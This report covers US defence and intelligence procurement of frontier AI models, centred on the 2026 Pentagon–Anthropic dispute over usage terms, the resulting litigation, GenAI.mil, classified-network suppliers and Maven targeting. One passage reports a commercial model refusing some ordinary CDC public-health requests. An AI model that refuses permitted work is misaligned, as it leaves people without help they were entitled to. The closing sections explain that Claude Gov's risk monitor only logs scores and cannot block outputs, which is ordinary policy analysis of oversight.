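# Government use of frontier AI in national security: procurement, contract disputes and dependence on private developers

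## The agencies, the companies and the events of 2024 to 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Only a handful of companies train such models, and since 2024 some of these companies have supplied them to US defence and intelligence agencies. The agencies license the models, on terms the developer helps to write, rather than owning them as they own aircraft. When they want a better model, they have to go back to a developer.

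In early 2026 that arrangement broke down between the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government then moved to shut the company out of federal work, and Anthropic sued. The titles of court cases use the name "Department of War" because the administration has called the department that since September 2025.

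### Why governments buy models instead of training them

Claude and its rivals are large language models. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that heard half of the dispute, described them in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) as algorithms trained on massive datasets to find patterns in language. The models respond to requests in ordinary words, and with access to software tools they can carry out a task without a person directing each step. Because they are not trained for a single job, an agency can use the same model for a budget, a computer program or intercepted messages.

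Agencies buy frontier models rather than build them largely because of cost. Training one takes data centres full of specialised chips, and a developer can recover the expense from its commercial customers, while an agency would bear it alone. The expense also recurs, because rivals overtake a leading model within months. The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 relies on private capital for computing power, including new data centres on military land, according to GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI*, a market analysis for government contractors. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes him on "tapping into America's commercial genius". A month before the strategy, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give its 3 million personnel access to commercial models.

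Buying frontier AI leaves the government with few people who know it from the inside. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency is the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to red-team the top models, that is, to attack them on purpose in search of dangerous abilities. He probably overstates this, since the Commerce Department has its own testing body, but the government clearly has little of this expertise.

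### The agencies

The Pentagon is the customer in the dispute. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed the 2025 agreement with Anthropic, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated with the company over the terms of use.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, conducts electronic surveillance for the US, breaks other countries' codes and protects the government's own networks. It therefore has reason to want the strongest models for itself and to worry about who else can use them. The NSA also answers to the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who oversees all the intelligence agencies. In October 2026, President Trump put Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

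The Commerce Department, a civilian agency, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. It also administers most US export controls, which restrict the technology that companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. Developers deal with both Commerce and the NSA. When Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google found their models making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, they told both the NSA and CAISI, according to VandeHei.

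These bodies do not always follow the same policy. Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a danger to the Pentagon's supply chain in early March 2026. By mid-April, White House officials were holding talks with the company that it called productive, and news outlets reported that the NSA, which is part of Hegseth's department, was starting to use Anthropic's newest model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would seek such projects with a company it called an intolerable risk.

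### The companies

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was taking too little account of risk (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and an interviewer speaking to Michael the next day put its value at listing at almost $2 trillion (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Claude Gov is its version of Claude for US national security users. Mythos is the strongest model line of 2026, which Anthropic offers only to selected users. Fable is the general release, with added safeguards.

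OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Google makes the Gemini models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok, which the Pentagon planned to install on both classified and unclassified networks, according to Annett and Giordano's National Defense University commentary, *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*. Palantir is a software company that builds the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's platform for battlefield intelligence and targeting. It differs from the other four companies because it uses models like theirs within its own software.

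### The contract terms and the legal powers

A developer's usage policy is the set of contract terms listing what customers may not do with its model. The policy for the Pentagon's use of Claude in January 2026 was looser than the one for ordinary customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection, but kept the two prohibitions that Anthropic would not give up. The court also found that the policy was purely contractual, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

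An "any lawful use" clause, by contrast, lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the developer. Hegseth made the clause compulsory in one of three memoranda of 9 January 2026. Together, the memoranda set an "AI-first" agenda for the department, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

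A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that buying from a supplier endangers national security. It allows the government to exclude that supplier from contracts and from other contractors' work on those contracts. Two statutes matter here:

- **Section 3252** (10 U.S.C. § 3252) belongs to the Pentagon alone and covers its national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons.
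- **Section 4713** (41 U.S.C. § 4713) is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) and gives a similar power to federal agencies more widely.

Congress requires companies to bring challenges under Section 4713 directly to the D.C. Circuit, but they can challenge a Section 3252 designation in a federal trial court first. Hegseth used both statutes against Anthropic, so on 9 March the company filed one case in Washington and another in San Francisco, and the two courts reached opposite results.

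### Chronology

The San Francisco court's judgment describes events up to April 2026 in detail, and most of them are undisputed. For the Washington case, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse maintains a running docket under *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) covers the government's latest filing.

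| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | US intelligence and defence agencies begin using Claude, including for classified work. |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon signs agreements with AI developers. Anthropic's runs for two years and is worth up to $200 million. |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. |
| 27 February 2026 | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth tells military contractors to stop doing business with the company. |
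| 3–4 March 2026 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk. The papers carry the date 3 March, and Anthropic receives notice on 4 March. |
| 26 March 2026 | The San Francisco court grants Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the government's measures. |
| 8 April 2026 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it hears the case. |
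| April 2026 | News reports say that the NSA has begun using Mythos. |
| 12 June 2026 | The US government issues an export control order. The NSA loses access to Mythos the same month. |
| 30 June 2026 | The government lifts the export control order. |
| 27 August 2026 | The San Francisco court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims and finds the Section 3252 designation unlawful. |
| 25 September 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one. |
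| 13 October 2026 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. |
| 18 November 2026 | The government urges the court to refuse. |
| 2–6 December 2026 | The NSA calls for a faster move to new encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI disclose that they have found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and the press reports that the NSA had asked them to pause such research. |

The rehearing petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. No outlet had reported a decision by 6 December.

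For now, the September ruling governs. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer pointed out in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government needed to win only once, and that contractors who use Claude on Pentagon work may have to report it and stop. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the tasks that Anthropic refuses to allow, which does not rule out other uses.

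Anthropic is still selling to other parts of the US government. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that the company had made Mythos 5.2 available through Amazon's cloud region for US government work. Access is limited to public-sector cybersecurity teams, and Anthropic vets them and decides which qualify.

### Dependence in both directions

These events all raise the question of what happens when a state relies on a capability from a developer that can set terms and that the state can punish.

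Officials stress the danger posed by the developer's terms of use. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael made a more practical argument on CNBC, saying that the Pentagon's suppliers are largely weapons developers, so a model they may not use for weapons development is a weak point in the supply chain, whatever its developer's motives.

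Anthropic argued in its petition for rehearing that the September ruling exposes American firms to retaliation whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Axios's *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer made a related point at the May hearing, saying that a government that does not trust a model can decline to buy it.

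Changing suppliers would be the ordinary remedy, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude. How well this works depends on the switching cost, meaning the time, money and lost capability involved in replacing one supplier's model with another's. If that cost is low, a developer's terms are only a nuisance, because the buyer can go elsewhere. As it rises, the terms work more like the veto Hegseth described, and the government is more tempted to coerce the supplier.

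Hegseth's own conduct is mixed evidence of how easily the Pentagon could replace Claude. At a meeting on 24 February he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. He also gave the company a deadline and said he might either exclude it as a security risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, on the ground that Claude was essential. The San Francisco court treated the second threat as evidence that nobody at the Pentagon really feared sabotage. That threat also suggests that replacing Claude looked harder inside the Pentagon than Hegseth let on, though negotiators may make threats they don't plan to carry out.

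The government can also put pressure on developers without buying from them. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in what he likens to a secret regulatory regime, and that it asked the leading developers to pause their work on encryption. He could not establish whether all of them did. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced tighter limits on access to the findings but no pause (Anthropic, 2026). The government had learned of the weaknesses because the two companies chose to report them.

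## How defence and intelligence agencies buy frontier models

An agency that wants a frontier model has to agree on a contract, get security officials to approve both the company and its service, find someone to run the model on a suitable network, and then give its staff access. The contract is usually the fastest step. Pentagon officials have made some AI awards in under a week, while Anthropic waited 18 months for one security clearance. A company that already has the approvals therefore has an advantage over rivals whose models may be just as good.

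The public record is much fuller for the Pentagon than for the intelligence agencies, which keep most of their contracts secret. Even so, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, complains that Congress and the public often cannot find out basic facts about the AI systems the Pentagon is adopting.

### Prototype agreements

The Pentagon's best-known direct purchases date from mid-2025. On 14 July, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI had received its award a month before the others. The awards were for developing "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps with little supervision.

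According to The Decoder, the four awards are prototype other transaction agreements, which fall outside the standard federal procurement rules. Congress allows these agreements partly to attract technology companies that find ordinary government contracting too slow and burdensome. The prototype version pays a company to develop and test something, in this case AI tools for military users built around the company's own model. If the prototype succeeds and the agency held a competition at the start, the agency can usually move to a production contract without holding another, so a modest prototype award can be worth far more to a company than its face value.

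The Pentagon has also simplified the opening competition for contracts. Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026), relaying an investigation by Wired, describes a CDAO programme called Tradewinds, in which a company uploads a video of up to five minutes on how its product meets one of the Pentagon's stated needs. A panel reviews the videos at least once a month and admits those it approves to an online marketplace, which only people with government or military email addresses can see. Products in the marketplace count as having already competed, so an official anywhere in the department can go straight to a contract. The law lets the Pentagon put up to $500 million into a single other transaction agreement without notifying Congress, and each of the 2025 awards is well below that.

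OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take part in Tradewinds, though none has confirmed that its current contract came through it. The programme had led to more than $3.26 billion in awards by February 2026.

Buying quickly is appealing because the leading model changes every few months, and a two-year competition would end with the purchase of an obsolete product. But faster purchases get less scrutiny. Procurement specialists warned in the same investigation about the lack of public reporting, and an expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that other transaction agreements are also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. That expert was describing a risk, and neither article shows that any of the four developers got its award improperly.

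### What the Pentagon gets for its money

The text of the agreements was not public until September 2026, when a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found that the companies had agreed to build prototypes for warfighting, intelligence, logistics and automated decision-making, in addition to providing access to software.

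They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on the likely abilities of future models, run simulated crises with its staff and forecast the risks of their products. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on military operations and threats to help them shape their products.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that the forecasting work is a conflict of interest because companies gain from playing up some dangers and playing down others. The rationale in the contracts is that developers can see the next wave of models coming and can help the Pentagon avoid strategic surprise. Both points seem right to some degree. The government has so little of this expertise in-house that it has started buying it from the suppliers it needs to judge, and adding a second supplier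 would not fully remove this dependence.

Later amendments widened the work, but the record of them is unreliable. One version of OpenAI's contract includes a clause asking for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it seldom turns down a request. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that a Justice Department lawyer confirmed this was the signed version, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the clause in a draft, that the company rejected it, and that the final agreement does not include it. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. Outsiders cannot determine whether the final agreement includes the clause without seeing the signed text.

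New contracts must also include standard terms, such as the "any lawful use" clause of January 2026, which led to the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Other terms concern political neutrality. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon's procurement policy office issued templates for enforcing the administration's rules on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in language models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). The White House memorandum behind the templates requires agencies to reserve the right to end a contract if a supplier refuses to fix a breach. Resellers of another company's model may also have to disclose any filters, hidden instructions or extra training they have added. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable.

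### Buying through partners

Agencies were using Claude before Anthropic had its own agreement with the CDAO. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's cloud, in an environment the Pentagon had already approved for secret data. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025, also through partner platforms.

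Buying a model through a partner is attractive because the partner already has a contract, an approved network and staff with clearances, so the developer only has to supply the model. In Anthropic's case, the court noted that the platform partners had accepted its usage policy for Pentagon work. The military was therefore using Claude under terms it had not itself negotiated line by line. The dispute over those terms began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon started discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions.

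Partners supply other models in the same way. According to the CDAO's July 2025 announcement, military commands and the Joint Staff could already use commercial models in an Army workspace that runs on Ask Sage software. Other users had them inside the Pentagon's own data platforms, including Advana, which handles business data, and the Maven Smart System. Defence contractors also sell the government products that contain Claude, or that their engineers wrote with its help. Nobody has published a count of these products, which makes it hard for the Pentagon to know how much it relies on any one model.

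### Government-wide deals

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the whole federal government, and civilian agencies can use its existing agreements to get frontier models. In August 2025 Anthropic and the GSA announced a deal covering all three branches of the federal government at $1 per user. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) describes the successor agreement of 27 October 2026, under which agencies pay for what they use, at a 40% discount and with no minimum spend. The offer extends to state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Agencies can buy from Anthropic directly, from resellers or, as the rollout proceeds, through the large cloud platforms.

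The new deal came a month after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, so one part of the government was extending a discount on a product that another part was excluding. Anthropic says that around 500 federal, state and local bodies use Claude and that the agreement could save the government $1 billion. An agency that came to depend on Claude when the price was nominal will now pay more as it uses more.

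GSA deals cover work only up to the sensitive unclassified level. Buyers also have to check which version of a model they are getting. In 2025 Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to make the model usable for its mission. Claude Gov exists partly to avoid that problem for national security users, whose normal work can resemble the dangerous requests that Anthropic trains its public models to refuse.

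### Security approval

Anthropic needed a facility clearance, which allows a company to handle classified information, and separate approvals for its service. For the clearance, investigators look at factors such as ownership, foreign influence and the people in charge. Individual employees still need their own clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon body that vets contractors, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months. The agency granted it while Anthropic's two prohibitions were in force, which the court took as one sign that the Pentagon had not seen the prohibitions as a security risk.

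The approval a service needs depends on the sensitivity of the data it will handle. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, sets common security standards for cloud services so that each agency does not have to start from scratch. The Pentagon adds its own scale of Impact Levels. In June 2025 the GSA and the Pentagon authorised Claude at FedRAMP High and at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which the court described as the highest certifications for unclassified work.

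| Level | What it permits |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | Unclassified government data whose loss or exposure could do severe harm, such as law enforcement or health records |
| Impact Level 4 (IL4) | Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, such as personnel files or technical data under export control |
| Impact Level 5 (IL5) | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified systems that serve national security |
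| Impact Level 6 (IL6) | Classified information up to secret |
| Impact Level 7 (IL7) | Highly restricted data above that |

IL7 is only a semi-official term (Breaking Defense, 2026). Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes it as covering "highly restricted data", which does not specify the networks the Pentagon means.

Moving from IL5 to IL6 changes the engineering as well as the paperwork. An ordinary customer sends requests over the internet to a data centre run by the developer or its cloud partner. A classified network has no open connection to the internet, so someone has to install and maintain a copy of the model on computers inside it. The buildings need their own protection and the staff need clearances. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle already run such facilities and have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9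 billion since December 2022.

Developers without their own classified cloud therefore need one of these companies, or a platform such as Palantir's. Developers may also have to send staff. Under an amendment dated 27 February 2026, OpenAI is to place engineers with the military to help install and use its system, and the Pentagon can send them to support combat commands overseas.

All of these approvals concern data protection. An IL6 authorisation is not evidence that a model summarises an intelligence report accurately or identifies the right building in a photograph. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked what internal tests the Pentagon runs to compare the accuracy of different suppliers' models for a given task.

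### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff access frontier models through GenAI.mil, a website that the department opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model. The War Department (2025) announced at the launch that every tool on the platform had IL5 certification. Staff can therefore use the platform for controlled unclassified information but not for classified information.

The Pentagon took longer to add suppliers to the platform than the launch suggested. It announced a partnership with OpenAI in February 2026, but OpenAI's version, ChatGPT Mil, went live more than six months later, on 31 August. xAI's Grok for Government was added the same day, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, published by the Pentagon's news service. Until then, the platform had offered only one model for almost nine months, although the Pentagon had advertised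 a choice of models. Officials had also meant to offer Claude, but the dispute over terms derailed the plan, according to DefenseScoop.

ChatGPT Mil is for document-heavy unclassified work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. The Pentagon suggests Grok for tasks such as researching the market before a purchase and managing supplies.

The department has published user numbers at regular intervals, against a potential audience of a little over 3 million:

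- **February 2026:** more than 1 million people, two months after the launch, in the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*.
- **May 2026:** more than 1.3 million.
- **June 2026:** more than 1.6 million, according to the CDAO (2026).
- **31 August 2026:** more than 1.7 million, a figure that appears in ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*.

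*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a much higher figure from a senior Pentagon official in late September. The figure is surprising because the earlier numbers count everyone who had ever used the platform, yet this single week exceeded the total reported three weeks before. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may have brought in many new users, or the official may have been counting something different, such as visits.

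High numbers are also a poor measure of how useful the platform is. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a Pentagon official says that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer did the work of four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to other software or to an email inbox, and could not build agents on it. The Pentagon says that staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there. Access may vary between users, or the department may count saved sets of instructions as agents when the official would not. One official's complaint is thin evidence, but it describes a common drawback of secure systems, which tend to leave out the connections that make commercial products productive.

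### Suppliers on classified networks

When Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out, Claude was the only frontier model the military relied on for classified work. Michael told reporters in September 2026 that this had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any single supplier might fall behind. By then the department had signed up others. xAI reached an agreement for classified systems by 23 February, and OpenAI followed on 27 February, the day of the break with Anthropic. On 1 May the Pentagon announced eight suppliers for both IL6 and IL7 networks in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

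| Company | What it offers | Ceiling of its 2025 CDAO award |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, which now includes xAI | Grok models | $200 million (to xAI) |
| OpenAI | GPT models, the basis of ChatGPT | $200 million |
| Google | Gemini models and cloud services | $200 million |
| Nvidia | Nemotron models, for building AI agents | No award |
| Reflection | Models from a start-up with Nvidia's backing | No award |
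| Microsoft | Cloud services and AI software | No award |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud services and access to several developers' models | No award |
| Oracle | Cloud services | No award |

The Pentagon did not publish an amount for any of the eight companies on the list, and the $200 million figures are for the earlier prototype awards. A Pentagon official told the Miami Herald that some of the companies had active contracts while others had only agreed to sign one, so a listed company does not necessarily have a model running on a classified network. When Warren wrote in July, she asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not released any model to the public at that point.

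The evidence of actual use is strongest for OpenAI and xAI. Michael said in September that military users of Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had reason to praise the replacements, but his remarks show that the military was using both. He also said that about 90% of classified work had moved off Claude and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

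Warren wants the full text of all eight agreements, including any terms the Pentagon gave these companies but refused to Anthropic. She says the department had told Congress nothing about the substance of the agreements beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

### Ceilings, spending and revenue

A contract's ceiling is the most the government may spend under it, though press reports often treat the ceiling as the price. Actual spending can be far lower. When the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract with a $200 million ceiling in June 2025, it committed just under $2 million at signing. It has not published how much it has since paid each of the four developers.

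Larger defence-technology contracts work the same way. The Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir runs for up to ten years with a ceiling of $10 billion, which the Army describes as a maximum that does not commit it to any spending. Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, has a similar deal with a $20 billion ceiling. Anduril's president said, "There's no money attached to it, this is just a contract vehicle." Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026) reports both statements, as well as two large recent Army orders from Palantir worth $127 million and $48.1 million, together less than 2% of the Palantir agreement's ceiling.

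The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calculated that nine AI firms had more than $5.8 billion set aside for their Pentagon work in one fiscal year. It included firms that merely own a large stake in a company with a CDAO award, so the total probably includes a good deal of cloud computing and other business. It therefore doesn't show how much the military spends on frontier models.

Even the contract ceilings are small relative to the developers' revenue. Spread evenly over two years, a $200 million Pentagon ceiling comes to $100 million a year. That would have been about 1% of OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve), which was about $10 billion in June 2025, and about 2% of Anthropic's, which passed $5 billion that August. Both companies have grown enormously since. Palantir, by contrast, earned $809 million from the US government, including agencies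 outside the Pentagon, in the three months to June 2026 alone.

A frontier developer can therefore afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, so the department gains little leverage by threatening to cancel a contract. Hegseth's order to military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic put much more of the company's income at risk than the $200 million agreement was likely to bring in.

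## What the models do inside military systems, and who controls them once installed

A developer that does not need the Pentagon's money might still have leverage over the department if it could monitor, change or switch off a model on a military network. In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during combat operations. The government later backed away from that claim in court. Anthropic's remaining influence over an installed model comes mostly from having trained it and from being able to withhold the next one. How much this influence matters depends on what the model is used for, and the best-documented use is in the Maven Smart System.

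### One report's path through Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The first version disappointed the military because, although it could recognise cars and people, officers were still passing information around on whiteboards, slides and paper, according to remarks by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, quoted in the online publication Pirate Wires. The Maven Smart System brings that work into a single on-screen map. By 2024 the US command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources.

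Palantir has published demonstrations of how a report moves through software of this kind. Wired magazine pieced the steps together, and Urgente24's *Cómo el ejército de Donald Trump usa IA para planificar ataques militares* retells them in detail. With what CSIS adds about Maven's screens, the sequence runs as follows:

1. **Detection.** Computer-vision software, which recognises objects in images, picks out unusual enemy movement and alerts an analyst. Maven draws a yellow box around a possible target, and a person can confirm or correct the label. This step does not need a language model.
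2. **Interpretation.** The analyst asks a chatbot which enemy unit is in the area. A language model such as Claude replies that it is probably an armoured attack battalion, judging by the pattern of equipment.
3. **Confirmation.** The analyst requests a reconnaissance drone to check.
4. **Options.** The analyst asks for three ways to attack. The model proposes an air strike, long-range artillery or a tactical team.
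5. **Decision.** The analyst sends the options to a commander, who chooses the tactical team.
6. **Planning.** The software studies the terrain, plots a route for the troops and assigns equipment to jam enemy communications. The analyst reviews the plan and orders the troops to move.

If the commander prefers an air strike, Maven's recommendation software proposes aircraft and munitions for the target, which a user can compare by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Urgente24 describes the recommendation software as part of Maven itself, beneath the layer that contains the language model.

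People make the formal decisions in this sequence, but the model strongly influences them. The commander picks from three options that the model drafted based on its own guess about the enemy unit. If the guess is wrong and the drone doesn't reveal the error, all three options may be bad. The demonstration is a sales tool, and real operations may include checks that Palantir left out.

Language models also do more routine work in Maven. Palantir connects them through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which lets users ask questions about documents they have uploaded, set up assistants for particular tasks and build small tools without writing code. Another feature helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said a language model can also take in thousands of detections from the computer-vision software and look for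 patterns over time.

The published evidence is mostly about speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. An unnamed official cited in a book on Maven said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgment, but it gives no error rates to support this.

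### Venezuela and Iran

Official statements establish that the military used Claude for serious work, but the details of particular operations come largely from unnamed people. Anthropic's public statement of 26 February listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations as uses.

In January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. According to press reports summarised by CSIS, the military used Claude in the operation through a Palantir system that the reports did not identify. What the model contributed remains unclear. The closest thing to official confirmation is a declaration in the San Francisco case, in which Michael said that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of the company's technology in an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California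 did not name the operation in describing this episode. It found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the ban, that Anthropic did not object to the use.

More is on the record about the Iran war, though most of it concerns Maven as a whole. CSIS reports that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many teams were working at once and planners had probably prepared many of the targets in advance. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) quotes Stanley on the Pentagon's need, exposed by the war, for a better way to plan operations against its stock of munitions over the following 90 days. Vincent's *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026) reports an interview with the digital and AI chief of Transportation Command, which moves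 troops and supplies, about the apps that technologists built during the war while sitting with the command's staff.

Accounts of Claude's part in the war come from unnamed sources. In a news report quoted by the link blog skybrian-links, such sources said Claude worked inside Maven, where it proposed targets, tracked logistics, summarised intelligence and evaluated strikes afterwards. Two of them said this was its first use in major war operations. One said commanders depended on the system so heavily that, if Amodei told the military to stop using it, the administration would use its legal powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. That is plausible, since President Trump's order of 27 February allowed a six-month phase-out and threatened Anthropic with consequences if it did not help.

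Maven has since become harder to do without, whichever model it uses. A memorandum by Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, made it a "program of record", which gives it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for 2027. The Marine Corps now requires units to file situation reports through an app in Maven, DefenseScoop reports. Stanley said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and was taking on logistics, readiness and budget data. A month later Palantir's technology chief said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's model with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

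### What Anthropic can do after delivery

The best evidence about control comes from the San Francisco case, in which Anthropic described how it delivers Claude Gov and the government offered nothing to contradict that description. Other developers may have different arrangements.

A developer can cut off an ordinary customer, who reaches the model over the internet. For Pentagon systems, Anthropic hands the model to the department or to a main contractor. The court found that Anthropic cannot then access, alter or shut down that copy, or read what military users type into it. Anthropic also told the D.C. Circuit in April that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios's *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). The Pentagon and its contractors can restrict access to the model, connect it to other software or turn it off, so some of the control still belongs to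 private companies, namely Palantir and the cloud providers.

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor gives prompts a risk score and records it, but cannot block a response or affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so a request that violates its usage policy could receive a high score without Anthropic learning of it. The network's operators could presumably read the log, so the monitor is more useful to the Pentagon for supervising its own staff than to Anthropic for enforcing its policy.

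The court found that a deployed model is static, contrary to the warning in Michael's memorandum that Claude might "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. Anthropic cannot patch the model as a company patches ordinary software. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, and the Pentagon can test the replacement before accepting it.

The Pentagon can therefore keep a version it trusts, but that version will fall behind newer models and will lack information about events after its training unless users supply it. A developer that refused to supply a successor would do serious damage over a year or so but could not stop an operation under way.

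Because the usage policy was purely contractual, Anthropic could enforce its two prohibitions only after hearing about a breach from a contractor, an official or the press. It could then complain, sue or end the agreement, but the installed copy would keep running in the meantime. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception. Claude Gov's monitor could not have made the model wait for such a call.

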